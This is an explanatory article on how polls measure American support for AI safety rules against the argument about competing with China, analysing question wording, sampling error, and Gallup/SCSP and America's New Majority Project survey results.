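# American public opinion on AI safety rules and competition with China

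## The argument about China and how pollsters test it

AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that build artificial intelligence, such as a duty to test a powerful system for dangerous uses before releasing it. Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on such rules, and many states have begun writing their own. Opponents often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Since 2018 pollsters have asked Americans in many forms about the choice between safety rules and staying ahead of China. They have mostly used trade-off questions, which pair an option with a drawback, such as safety rules that slow the country's AI development.

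The argument is that rules slow American developers and raise their costs, especially when every state writes different ones, while Chinese developers catch up, and that the country that leads in AI gains economic and military power over the other. President Donald Trump made the first part of this case in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which states that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The order also calls for preemption, meaning a federal law or order that bars states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in *Will AI's Future be American?* that losing to China risks a world order of state surveillance and coercion. In September 2026, Trump said "whoever wins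 AI wins," as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Voters matter to this argument because their fears can become laws. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, complained in January 2026 that Western countries were less optimistic about AI, and worried that 1,200 state laws could make America lose the race, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. Part of the industry has taken the case directly to voters. Fortune (2025) described a $100 million network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums) called Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network planned donations and digital ads for the 2026 midterm elections, and said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

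Polls can measure whether people would accept safety rules that caused the United States to lose its lead over China in AI, but not whether the rules would have that effect. The answers also depend a good deal on how the pollster describes the loss.

### Four ways to vary a trade-off question

A wording effect is a difference in results caused by how a question is phrased or what comes before it. Trade-off questions about AI can easily produce one, because the pollster decides whether to name China, whether to mention a drawback of the safety option, how extreme to make the opposing option, and whether to offer "not sure". The two invented questions below ask about the same policy, a compulsory government test for the most powerful AI systems, but differ in all four respects.

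> **Version A.** Which comes closer to your view? (1) Companies should have to pass a government safety test before they release their most powerful AI systems. (2) Companies should be free to release any AI system they like, with no safety rules at all.

> **Version B.** Which comes closer to your view? (1) Companies should have to pass a government safety test before they release their most powerful AI systems, even if this slows American AI development. (2) Companies should run their own safety tests and publish the results, so that the United States stays ahead of China. (3) Not sure.

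Version B should produce a lower percentage for the government test, probably a much lower one.

The drawback stated in Version B may account for a large part of the drop. *Writing Survey Questions*, from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, describes a test the center ran in January 2003. Asked about military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, 68% of Americans were in favor and 25% opposed. When the interviewers added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties," 43% were in favor and 48% opposed. Respondents who answer Version A have to think of the drawbacks unaided, and many will not think of any, so opponents of safety rules can fairly object that the question leaves them out. But Version B assumes that testing slows development, which is disputed. Supporters of the rules can fairly object that people who doubt this have to answer as though it were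 true.

Naming China should push answers in the same direction, because more people choose a specific threat than a general category. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism," which 52% chose, while 33% chose domestic policy. The analogy is imperfect because the poll came a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a rival in technology may worry people less. It also matters where the question mentions China. Version B presents staying ahead of China as a benefit of the company option. A pollster could instead add "even if China takes the lead" to the safety option, which would make a Chinese lead a drawback of that option.

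The opposing option in Version A is no rules at all, so someone who wants light rules is left with the government test. A large majority for the test would therefore show that people reject having no rules, which is a weaker finding than support for this particular rule. Version B offers a moderate alternative, which should draw some of the people who want light rules away from the test. Version A doesn't follow Pew's advice that closed questions, which have a fixed list of answers, should include all reasonable responses.

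Offering "not sure" lowers the percentages on both sides. Suppose 60% choose the test and 40% choose the alternative when those are the only answers. If 15% of each group would have chosen "not sure," the result becomes 51% to 34%, with 15% unsure. The test now has only a bare majority, although people who pick a side still split 60 to 40. In practice, the unsure may come more from one side than the other, so the lead could grow or shrink. The percentage who say they are unsure, called the don't-know share, depends heavily on whether the pollster offers that answer. Polls with different don't-know shares are hard to compare on their headline figures alone.

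Versions A and B differ in four ways, so comparing their results can't show which change affected the answers. Pollsters can find out by changing one thing at a time and assigning respondents to the versions at random. The two groups then differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. Most published polls don't include such a test, so readers have to judge the likely effect of the wording from the question itself.

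Because pollsters can choose among wordings, their published results can also show a sponsor effect, which is a difference that comes from who paid for the poll, through wording, choice of questions or selective release. Without falsifying anything, a group that wanted to report high support for government testing could choose Version A, and its opponents could choose Version B.

### Question formats, order and published results

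Both invented questions are forced choices, which make respondents pick one of two or more stated positions, though "not sure" can also be an option. A support-or-oppose item instead presents a single policy, often after a sentence of argument from each side. It can show whether people find a proposal acceptable, but it is a weak test of priorities, because someone can support safety testing in one item and faster development in the next without having to rank them, as a forced choice between the two would require.

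A third format asks people whether they agree with a statement. Its known weakness is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. According to Pew Research Center, less educated and less informed respondents are more prone to it, and the presence of an interviewer makes it worse. Acquiescence inflates support for whatever position the statement takes, so some people will agree that "The government should make sure that AI is safe" or that "Strict AI rules would help China" without having a settled view. Pew considers it better to have people choose between alternative statements. When it tested that change in an experiment, both the overall result and the pattern of answers by education shifted.

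Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones. In December 2008, Pew found that 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among people who had just been asked about President Bush's performance. This is a contrast effect, in which an earlier question drives answers apart. Questions can also produce an assimilation effect, which makes answers more alike. In November 2008, 66% thought Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, but 81% did after first being asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Either effect could occur in an AI survey. Ten questions about bioweapons and loss of human control could make the safety option in an eleventh look more urgent, and a run of questions about Chinese military power might make it look less urgent. Effortmark's *Book review* of *Questions and Answers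 in Attitude Surveys*, a study of how wording and order alter answers, quotes the conclusion that such effects "can be very large" and "are difficult to predict."

The order of the answer options also matters. People tend to pick options near the top when they read a questionnaire, and the last ones they heard when they are polled by telephone. Pollsters shuffle the options, which spreads the bias evenly among them but doesn't remove it.

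To check any of this, a reader needs the topline, the published list of questions with results for the whole sample. A good topline gives the exact wording and order of the questions, which press releases usually omit. Crosstabs are tables that break the results down by group, such as party or age. Readers can use them to find the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the same answer.

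None of these formats measures salience, which is how much weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote. A person can favor strict AI rules and never cast a vote on that basis. Measuring salience requires separate questions, and their wording also affects the answers. An issue nearly always looks more important when pollsters list it as an option than when respondents have to name it themselves. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy as the issue that mattered most when Pew listed it among five options, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words.

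### Samples and the margin of error

Pollsters find their respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of home addresses. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys. Panel companies attract these volunteers by offering rewards or money, according to OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government. Pollsters then weight the panel's answers, counting some more heavily than others so that the results better reflect the population. If young men make up 10% of adults but 5% of the respondents, each young man's answer counts double.

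Many AI polls use opt-in panels, which are cheap and fast. But people who join these panels may differ from people who do not in ways that weighting by age, race or education cannot correct. In 2010 a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, judged such samples "generally less accurate than probability samples." A second task force was milder in 2013, finding that they had often done well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear in other areas. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes both verdicts. Polls about AI rules fall outside election polling, so there is no election result to check them against.

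The margin of error describes the uncertainty that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. At the usual 95% confidence level the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the proportion who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of respondents. If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, and pollsters normally report this maximum, as AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains.

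The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives results from a June 2026 online survey of 1,007 likely voters. With *p* at 0.5, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is 0.25 / 1,007, or about 0.000248. Its square root is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.0309, or 3.1 percentage points, compared with the 4.2 points the institute reported.

Weighting probably explains the gap between the two margins. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people and varies more from one sample to the next. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so squaring the ratio of the two margins gives the design effect: (4.2 / 3.09)² is about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 544, which means the weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample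 of 544 people. The method can be checked against a 2026 survey of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which reported a design effect of 1.67. With that figure, the formula gives a margin of 3.49 points, and the published margin is 3.48.

Even the larger margin, though, comes from a formula that assumes random selection, and AAPOR holds that a margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in surveys at all. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk given at AAPOR's 2026 conference, quotes the association's warning that reporting one is "misleading." The 4.2 points are best read as a minimum. They also leave out wording effects, which can be much larger. The casualties clause in Pew's Iraq question moved support by 25 points.

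The margin of error on one answer's lead over another is about twice the survey's reported margin, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. This is because a sample that overstates support for one answer by chance probably understates support for the other. In the survey of 1,007, the margin on a lead is about 8 points.

Estimates for party subgroups are even less certain because each subgroup contains fewer people. The table shows the formula applied to the party shares in the same sample, assuming that the design effect of 1.85 holds within each party.

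| Group | Share of sample | Approximate respondents | Margin before design effect | Margin with design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35% | 352 | ±5.2 points | ±7.1 points |
| Republicans | 34% | 342 | ±5.3 points | ±7.2 points |
| Independents | 28% | 282 | ±5.8 points | ±7.9 points |

The real margins could be larger because these shares are weighted. If the pollster had to weight a party up, fewer of its members took the survey than the table suggests. The gap between the parties also has a larger margin of error than either party's result, because it combines the errors of both. If the two groups are independent, that margin is √(7.1² + 7.2²), or about 10 points. A gap of 6 or 7 points between Democrats and Republicans in a single poll of this size could therefore easily be chance, and is convincing only if other polls find it too.

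## The Gallup surveys on safety rules and slower development

In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 80% said it should. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that wants the United States to win its technological competition with China and other rivals. The two organizations surveyed a new sample in June 2026.

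The first survey took place online in April and May 2025 with 3,128 adults, according to *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025). Gallup (2025) describes its panel for such work as probability-based and not opt-in, so a margin of error is meaningful here. The simple formula gives a margin of at most 1.8 points for a sample of this size, or about 2.4 with a design effect as large as the one in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

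*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Gallup article by Vigers and Lall, reports how Americans chose between two positions. The first was that the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security," even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly." The second was that it should develop AI "as quickly as possible, even if it means reducing rules" on the same two subjects. The first position was chosen by 80% and the second by 9%, while 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, compared with 79% of Republicans and independents. That 9-point gap is probably too large to be chance in a sample this big, but large majorities in every group chose the rules.

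### What the wording contributes to the 80%

Both positions come with a drawback, which makes the question fairer than one that mentions a drawback for only one, but the drawbacks are unequal. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or of ten years, and someone who doesn't care about the pace of AI loses nothing by accepting it. Having fewer rules on safety and data security sounds like a personal danger to the respondent. The speed option is also extreme, so a person who wants AI to develop quickly, but not as quickly as possible, has to choose the rules or say they are unsure. These features should all raise the 80%.

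Mentioning slower development should lower support for safety rules, though probably not by much. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations when the question didn't mention slower development. The two questions differ in other ways too, so the 17-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of mentioning it.

The word "maintain" implies that safety rules already exist, but Congress had passed no general law on AI safety when Gallup asked. Keeping a rule is easier to approve of than creating one, because people don't have to picture a new agency or a new burden on companies, and the alternative is removing a protection. The 80% is therefore likely to be higher than support for new rules would be. It includes people who are content with whatever rules they imagine are in force, and may also include people who want much stricter ones,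 because the question gave them no better option. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules Americans wanted to keep.

Other evidence suggests that the majority does not depend on this one word. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025, about five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals.

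Few people in the Gallup survey wanted to cut rules, either. Given a list of policy options, 41% supported workforce training and education, 40% more government funding for AI research, 23% tax incentives for AI companies and 17% less regulation, Uchida reports. Since only 9% chose speed, at least 8% of adults must have supported less regulation but declined the speed option, perhaps because they did not want to give up rules on safety and data security in particular.

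The question is also double-barreled. It combines AI safety with data security, so its result can't show which of them people were answering about. Data security means protecting personal and other sensitive information from theft or misuse. Many people worry about it because of hacked accounts and stolen card numbers, even if they have never thought about dangerous AI systems. Someone who cares only about privacy would probably choose the rules, and so would someone who cares only about AI-assisted bioweapons. Respondents worried about China might choose them too, if data security makes them think of foreign hackers. Gallup could have separated the two subjects by asking half the sample about AI safety and the other half about data security.

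The question, as Gallup reports it, does not mention any rival country. This is its most important feature for the argument about China, because a respondent could accept slower development but not accept falling behind another country.

The same survey contains some evidence that mentioning foreign rivals can change people's answers. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% supported the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, while 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to consider other nations developing the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. If mentioning a rival shifted answers to the trade-off question by the same number of percentage points, support for the rules would fall from 80% to about 64%, and support for speed would rise from 9% to about 23%.

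This analogy is loose because countries build weapons with rivals in mind, so what rivals do bears more directly on weapons than on safety rules. But a question that described the rules as giving China the lead might have a larger effect than one that only mentioned China. For more respondents to choose speed than the rules, about 36 of every 100 would have to switch sides. Even the casualties clause in Pew's Iraq question had a smaller effect. A switch that large would be remarkable, though not impossible if several changes in wording pushed in the same direction.

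A question from the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll allows a rough check on the other two features. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% said businesses should prioritize getting AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favored rapid advances. The reported wording doesn't include "maintain", mention data security or name a rival. Because the two answers add up to 100%, a fair comparison requires estimating what Gallup would have found if its unsure respondents had picked a side. Support for the rules would then have been between 80% and 91%, depending on how those respondents split, or 3 to 14 points above the Harris result.

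Gallup's wording may explain some of that difference, and so may the subject, since Harris asked about businesses and Gallup asked about the government. The Harris question was also biased, because it associated speed with rushing and mistakes. Even so, "maintain" and "data security" probably did not produce most of the 80%, since a question without those words got a similar result.

### Independent testing and trust

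Gallup also asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release. Independent experts were the most common choice, at 72%, followed by the government at 48% and each company at 37%. People could evidently pick more than one answer, since the shares add up to well over 100%. The question did not mention any drawbacks to testing, so it is weaker evidence of people's priorities than the trade-off question, but it is better evidence of the kind of rules they have in mind. They seem to want someone other than the developer to check AI systems, but they are less sure that it should be the government.

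They were similarly divided over who should write the rules. Just over half (54%) said the US government should create rules for private AI companies, 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, and only 16% wanted each company to be allowed to make its own. Again the answers overlap. The 54% is surprisingly low given that 80% wanted the government to maintain safety and security rules in the trade-off question. At least 26% of adults must have wanted that without also saying that the government should create the rules. Some may have thought the necessary rules existed already, and others may have preferred standards that the industry agreed on for itself. Supporters of a new federal law therefore can't assume that the whole 80% agrees with them.

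Just 2% of respondents fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions and 29% trusted it somewhat, while 40% distrusted it somewhat and 20% fully. Among people who chose the rules in the trade-off question, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who chose speed.

Distrust of AI is probably one reason people want safety rules, but three in ten supporters of the rules trusted it. The trust question was also about fairness and bias, and did not cover bioweapons or the loss of human control, which are other reasons to want rules. Someone could trust AI to judge a loan application fairly and still fear what a terrorist might do with it.

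Among people who used AI, 46% trusted it, compared with 23% of those who did not use it, although nearly half of users distrusted it. Gallup and SCSP suggested that wider adoption might build public confidence over time. If it did, support for the rules might weaken. The causation could also run the other way, if people who already trusted AI were the first to use it.

### How people can want both the lead and the rules

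In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% chose the rules, at least 59% of adults both wanted the lead and accepted slower development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) also reports majority support for U.S. leadership in AI.

The two answers don't necessarily conflict, though an opponent of strict rules may see them as a refusal to face the choice. Gallup said only that the rules would slow development, not that the United States would lose its lead. Whether it would depends on how large the lead is. A respondent might believe that American companies are a year ahead of China and that safety testing will delay them by three months. If Chinese companies keep to their present pace, the United States will still be nine months ahead. A respondent who expects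 the same delay but thinks the lead is only two months would have to choose between the rules and the lead.

Most Americans did not seem to think the United States had a comfortable lead, however. Only 12% said it was moving ahead of other countries in AI development, while 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind and 32% were unsure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that just 15% were confident the country would have the most advanced AI in a decade. A belief that the United States has time to spare may therefore explain some of the overlap, but probably not most of it.

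A simpler explanation is that leading in AI was not everyone's first priority. Respondents could call the lead important without giving anything up for it, and how strongly they felt varied greatly by age. Having more advanced AI than other countries was very important to 26% of adults under 30, 40% of people in their thirties, 55% of those aged 40 to 64, and 64% of those 65 and older. A young adult can consistently want the United States to lead and want safe AI more. Yet Gallup found majorities for the rules in all the key subgroups it examined, which suggests that many older people who cared a lot about the lead also accepted slower development.

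Some respondents may not have believed that rules and leadership conflict. Vigers and Lall report that people who trust AI less also tend to use it less, so a respondent could reasonably think that safety rules would make people more willing to adopt American AI and would strengthen the industry in the long run. Others may have thought of leadership as shared with allies. When asked how the United States should advance its AI technology, 42% favored working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% favored a smaller group of the closest allies, and only 14% favored working independently. Only 30% of Republicans favored the broad coalition, compared with 58% of Democrats, but just 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. Someone who counts on allied laboratories as well as American ones may see less danger in a slower pace at home.

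The survey results fit each of these explanations. Some people probably never compared the two wishes, because Gallup asked about them separately. To make people compare them, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still want the rules if having them meant losing the lead.

### SCSP's interest in the result

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, started the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021 after chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists a former deputy secretary of defense and a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee among those who would lead it with him. SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. SCSP was inspired by a Cold War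 project that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. SCSP's *What We Do* states that the organization aims to make sure America is in a position "to win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030," and describes the rivalry with China and Russia as intensifying.

The 80% result is much harder to attribute to a sponsor effect than it would be if the sponsor were a group that campaigns for AI safety. SCSP had no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's willingness to slow down, and it had some reason to hope for more support for speed. It could easily have increased that support by mentioning a foreign rival, as the survey did in its question about weapons.

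This reasoning has limits. SCSP campaigns for competitiveness rather than against rules. Schmidt argued at its launch that the government "cannot be a passive actor," and an organization with so many defense officials has its own reasons to value data security. The result is less awkward for SCSP than it would be for a company fighting safety laws. Other findings suit SCSP well, including the public's doubts about whether the United States is keeping up. The trade-off question also left out China, so SCSP's sponsorship gives no assurance about how people would answer if the question mentioned it. The sponsorship makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but it doesn't correct the effects of the word "maintain" or of pairing safety with data security.

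### The 2026 survey

Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults online in June 2026. Gallup's summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), focuses on use, trust, training and the economy. It gives no new figure for the choice between safety rules and faster development and does not indicate whether Gallup repeated the question, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 80% has changed.

The share of Americans who called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68%. The margin of error on a change between two samples of this size is about 3 points, even with a generous design effect, so the rise is almost certainly real. AI use also increased significantly, and more than twice as many people had asked an AI for help with the technology as had asked another person. But trust in AI remained low and largely unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that adoption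 would build confidence, at least over one year, and against any expectation that support for rules would fade just because people got used to AI.

In 2025, 62% of respondents expected AI to raise workplace productivity and 53% expected it to boost economic growth, though 61% thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. By 2026, people were less optimistic about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs. That year, 66% supported on-the-job programs to teach workers AI skills. This is hard to compare with the 41% who supported workforce training in 2025, because the earlier figure comes from a list of competing policy options and the training was described differently.

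Gallup's separate surveys with Bentley University show a similar shift. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes. People who expect less from AI have less to lose if it develops slowly, so these changes should, if anything, have made the rules more attractive, unless worry about China grew over the same year.

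## A 2024 survey that asked the same question before and after raising China

Gallup's trade-off question did not mention a rival. A year earlier, in May 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, tested the argument about China more directly. It asked registered voters whether they wanted limits on AI development, raised the possibility of China leading the world in AI, and then asked about limits again. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. The project published the full results in June 2024 as *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*.

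These figures are out of date because AI and public attention to it have changed greatly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by March 2026 Americans were using AI more and thinking worse of it, and that a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. The 50% is therefore not a measure of current support. The survey is still useful because it recorded how much the same people's answers changed within a single interview.

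### Backers and sample

America's New Majority Project is an initiative of Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The project's mission includes "strategic messaging guidance" for candidates and activists. The project's polling partner is McLaughlin & Associates, whose chief executive, John McLaughlin, was an adviser and pollster for Donald Trump in 2016, according to the firm. The McLaughlin brothers first met Trump in 1986, according to The Hill's *Meet Trump's most trusted pollsters*.

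The project's summary of the results includes advice on how to use them. According to the summary, the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions on AI development in the US," but rapid development is still a minority position. The survey was therefore partly a test of a political message. A sponsor testing a message has some reason to choose questions that help it work, so any sponsor effect probably exaggerated the fall in support for limits. Sponsor influence is less likely to explain why 50% still wanted limits at the end.

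McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online between May 11 and May 14. The firm sent invitations at random within geographic units that it had matched to expected turnout. The published method does not identify the list or panel the invited voters came from, so the random invitations do not make this a probability sample. If the voters came from an opt-in panel, the reported margin of 2.2 points has little meaning. The margin also makes no allowance for weighting, since it is exactly what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people.

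### The four questions

The pollsters first asked whether respondents preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that put limits on its development. Respondents preferred limits by 66% to 19%, with 15% unsure. The question gave no drawback for either option and didn't mention safety or China. "Limits" could mean anything from a safety test to a ban, which may be one reason the figure is lower than the 80% who chose to maintain safety rules in Gallup's survey. The speed option was also more appealing than Gallup's because it offered Americans a freedom without mentioning the loss of any rules.

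The pollsters then presented the claim that a slowdown in American AI development might let China and its ruling Communist Party take the global lead in the technology. They asked respondents which was the greater risk to the safety of the American people. Of the respondents, 43% chose China becoming the leader, 36% chose rapid development in the United States, and 22% were unsure. The pollsters did not present a counterargument, such as that some safety rules would barely slow development.

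The survey then asked how much respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements to limit AI. Of the respondents, 74% had no trust, 14% trusted it somewhat and 4% trusted it a great deal. This question could easily have changed what people understood by "limits," because it gave anyone who had imagined both countries slowing down together a reason to imagine the United States slowing down alone.

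Finally, the pollsters repeated their opening question with the word "Now" in front of it. This time 50% preferred limits, 33% preferred speed and 17% were unsure. The question still did not mention China, but respondents had just answered two questions about it.

At least 10% of respondents feared Chinese leadership more than rapid American development but did not choose speed, since 43% had named China as the greater risk and only 33% chose speed at the end.

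### How many people changed their answer

| Answer | Before the China questions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% | +2 |

The lead for limits fell from 47 points (66 − 19) at the start to 17 points (50 − 33) at the end, a swing of 30 points. Each 1% of respondents who switch from limits to speed cuts the lead by 2 points, because limits loses a point and speed gains one, so the swing does not mean that 30% of respondents changed their answer.

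Support for limits fell by 16 points, so at least 16% of respondents, or about 320 people, must have changed their answer. If 14% moved from limits to speed and 2% from limits to "don't know," those moves alone would produce the final result, including the 30-point swing in the margin between limits and speed. Each move from limits to speed counts twice in that margin, so the total is (14 × 2) + 2 = 30. Rounding could change the minimum by about a point.

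The true number could be much higher, because people who change their answers in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The table shows two invented patterns of change that both start at 66%, 19% and 15% and end at 50%, 33% and 17%.

| Movement | Fewest possible changes | More changes in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| From limits to speed | 14% | 19% |
| From limits to don't know | 2% | 5% |
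| From speed to limits | 0% | 5% |
| From don't know to limits | 0% | 3% |
| **Total who changed** | **16%** | **32%** |

The share of respondents who changed their answer could in theory be as high as 84%. The two results for limits, 66% and 50%, add up to 116%, so at least 16% of respondents must have chosen limits both times, but everyone else could have switched. The true share is probably much lower. Still, 16% of voters moving in one direction would look like persuasion, while 32% moving in both directions would suggest that many of them had no firm opinion. The project did not publish a crosstab of each person's two answers, which would show how many moved each way. Its report states that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favor of rapid development, but that figure is the net gain, not the share of people who switched.

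Sampling error can't explain the 16-point fall in support for limits. The same people answered both times, so an unusual sample would affect both results. Even if 84% of them had changed their answer, the margin of error on the fall would be about 4 points under the usual formula for a random sample.

America's New Majority Project found changes of the same size as those Gallup later found by mentioning foreign rivals in a question about autonomous weapons. The exact match is a coincidence, but both results suggest that mentioning a rival can shift opinion substantially without reversing a large majority.

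### Shifts by party, age, race and sex

| Group | Limits, before → after | Speed, before → after | Fall in lead for limits | Named China as greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 66% → 50% | 19% → 35% | 32 points | 47% |
| Democrats | 64% → 50% | 24% → 36% | 26 points | 37% |
| Independents | 67% → 51% | 14% → 26% | 28 points | 45% |
| Gen Z | 55% → 53% | 34% → 35% | 3 points | 23% |
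| Millennials | 60% → 50% | 25% → 33% | 18 points | 41% |
| Gen X | 65% → 46% | 16% → 36% | 39 points | 44% |
| Baby Boomers and older | 73% → 52% | 14% → 30% | 37 points | 49% |
| Women | 70% → 51% | 15% → 30% | 34 points | 42% |
| Men | 61% → 49% | 25% → 36% | 23 points | 44% |
| White | 68% → 50% | 17% → 31% | 32 points | 45% |
| Hispanic | 65% → 53% | 21% → 34% | 25 points | 37% |
| Black | 58% → 47% | 25% → 38% | 24 points | 36% |
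| Asian | 60% → 41% | 33% → 41% | 27 points | 45% |

Party made little difference, even though Republican politicians often make the argument about China. Republicans and Democrats were 2 points apart on limits at the start and level at the end. The lead for limits fell 6 points more among Republicans, but with a little over 700 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

The lead for limits fell by 37 points among Baby Boomers and older voters and by 39 among Gen X, but hardly at all among Gen Z, the youngest adults. Gen Z was also the only group in the table in which clearly more people named rapid American development (53%) than China (23%) as the greater risk, though there were small differences among Democrats, Hispanic voters and Black voters. Gallup's 2025 survey supports the general pattern, since far fewer young adults than old ones considered it very important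 for the United States to lead in AI.

The exact Gen Z figures are less certain. Nearly half of Gen Z voters said they trusted the Chinese Communist Party at least somewhat to comply with limits, including 16% who trusted it a great deal. Among Baby Boomers and older voters, 1% trusted it a great deal and 89% had no trust. Some of this contrast may come from bad data. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* describes people who rush through surveys for the rewards without trying to answer truthfully, and who disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2023 test, average errors for those two groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. The problem is worst for rare attitudes. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* gives the example of an opt-in poll that may have misled the public about Holocaust denial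 among young adults. If the project used an opt-in panel, the 16% figure could be wrong for the same reason.

The subgroup samples were also small. Voters aged 18 to 29 made up 15% of the total, or about 300 people, and Asian voters only 4%, or about 80. Even a random sample of 80 has a margin of error of 11 points, so the tie among Asian voters at the end is weak evidence.

### Real concern or prompting

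Some people may not have thought about China when they first answered, and may have changed their minds for a good reason once they did. The pollsters certainly did not create their hostility to China. In a spring 2024 survey, Pew Research Center (2024) found that 81% of Americans had an unfavorable view of the country, including 43% with a very unfavorable view. This explanation also fits the finding that the groups most worried about China generally moved furthest, although women moved further than men despite being about equally worried.

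But the questions may also have prompted an answer that people would not otherwise have given. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, say that people answer a question by interpreting it, retrieving relevant beliefs, forming a judgment and choosing a response. Earlier questions can affect every step. After two questions about China, the country would come to mind easily, and someone who had just called it the greater risk might choose speed to seem consistent.

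The effect can be strong when people know little about a subject. In an earlier experiment, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal in Congress. Support was 12.5% after unrelated questions and 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation. Many respondents apparently thought the bill was an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made the issue clear. Limits on AI were also unfamiliar to many voters in 2024, and the project never explained what the limits would be.

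Both explanations may be partly right. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that researchers usually treat such effects as measurement flaws, but an earlier question sometimes causes a real and lasting change by showing people that something they care about is relevant. A voter who kept hearing about China during a campaign might end up in the same position as these respondents. But that voter would probably hear the other side too, whereas the respondents heard one claim and answered again almost at once. Limits still led by 17 points under these conditions, which favored the China argument.

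Asking a question twice can itself affect the answers. Respondents may guess that the pollster expects them to change, particularly when the question now begins with "Now," or they may repeat their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six experiments in which measuring opinions more than once tended to give the same results as measuring them once. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this on 13,163 people and found that repetition slightly reduced the measured effects on average. For example, people support spending on "assistance to the poor" more than spending on "welfare." In a probability sample, that gap was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 when each person answered one version,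 and 0.16 when each answered both. Repetition may therefore have made the measured fall in support for limits smaller, but that is only a guess, because these studies assigned people to conditions at random and the project did not.

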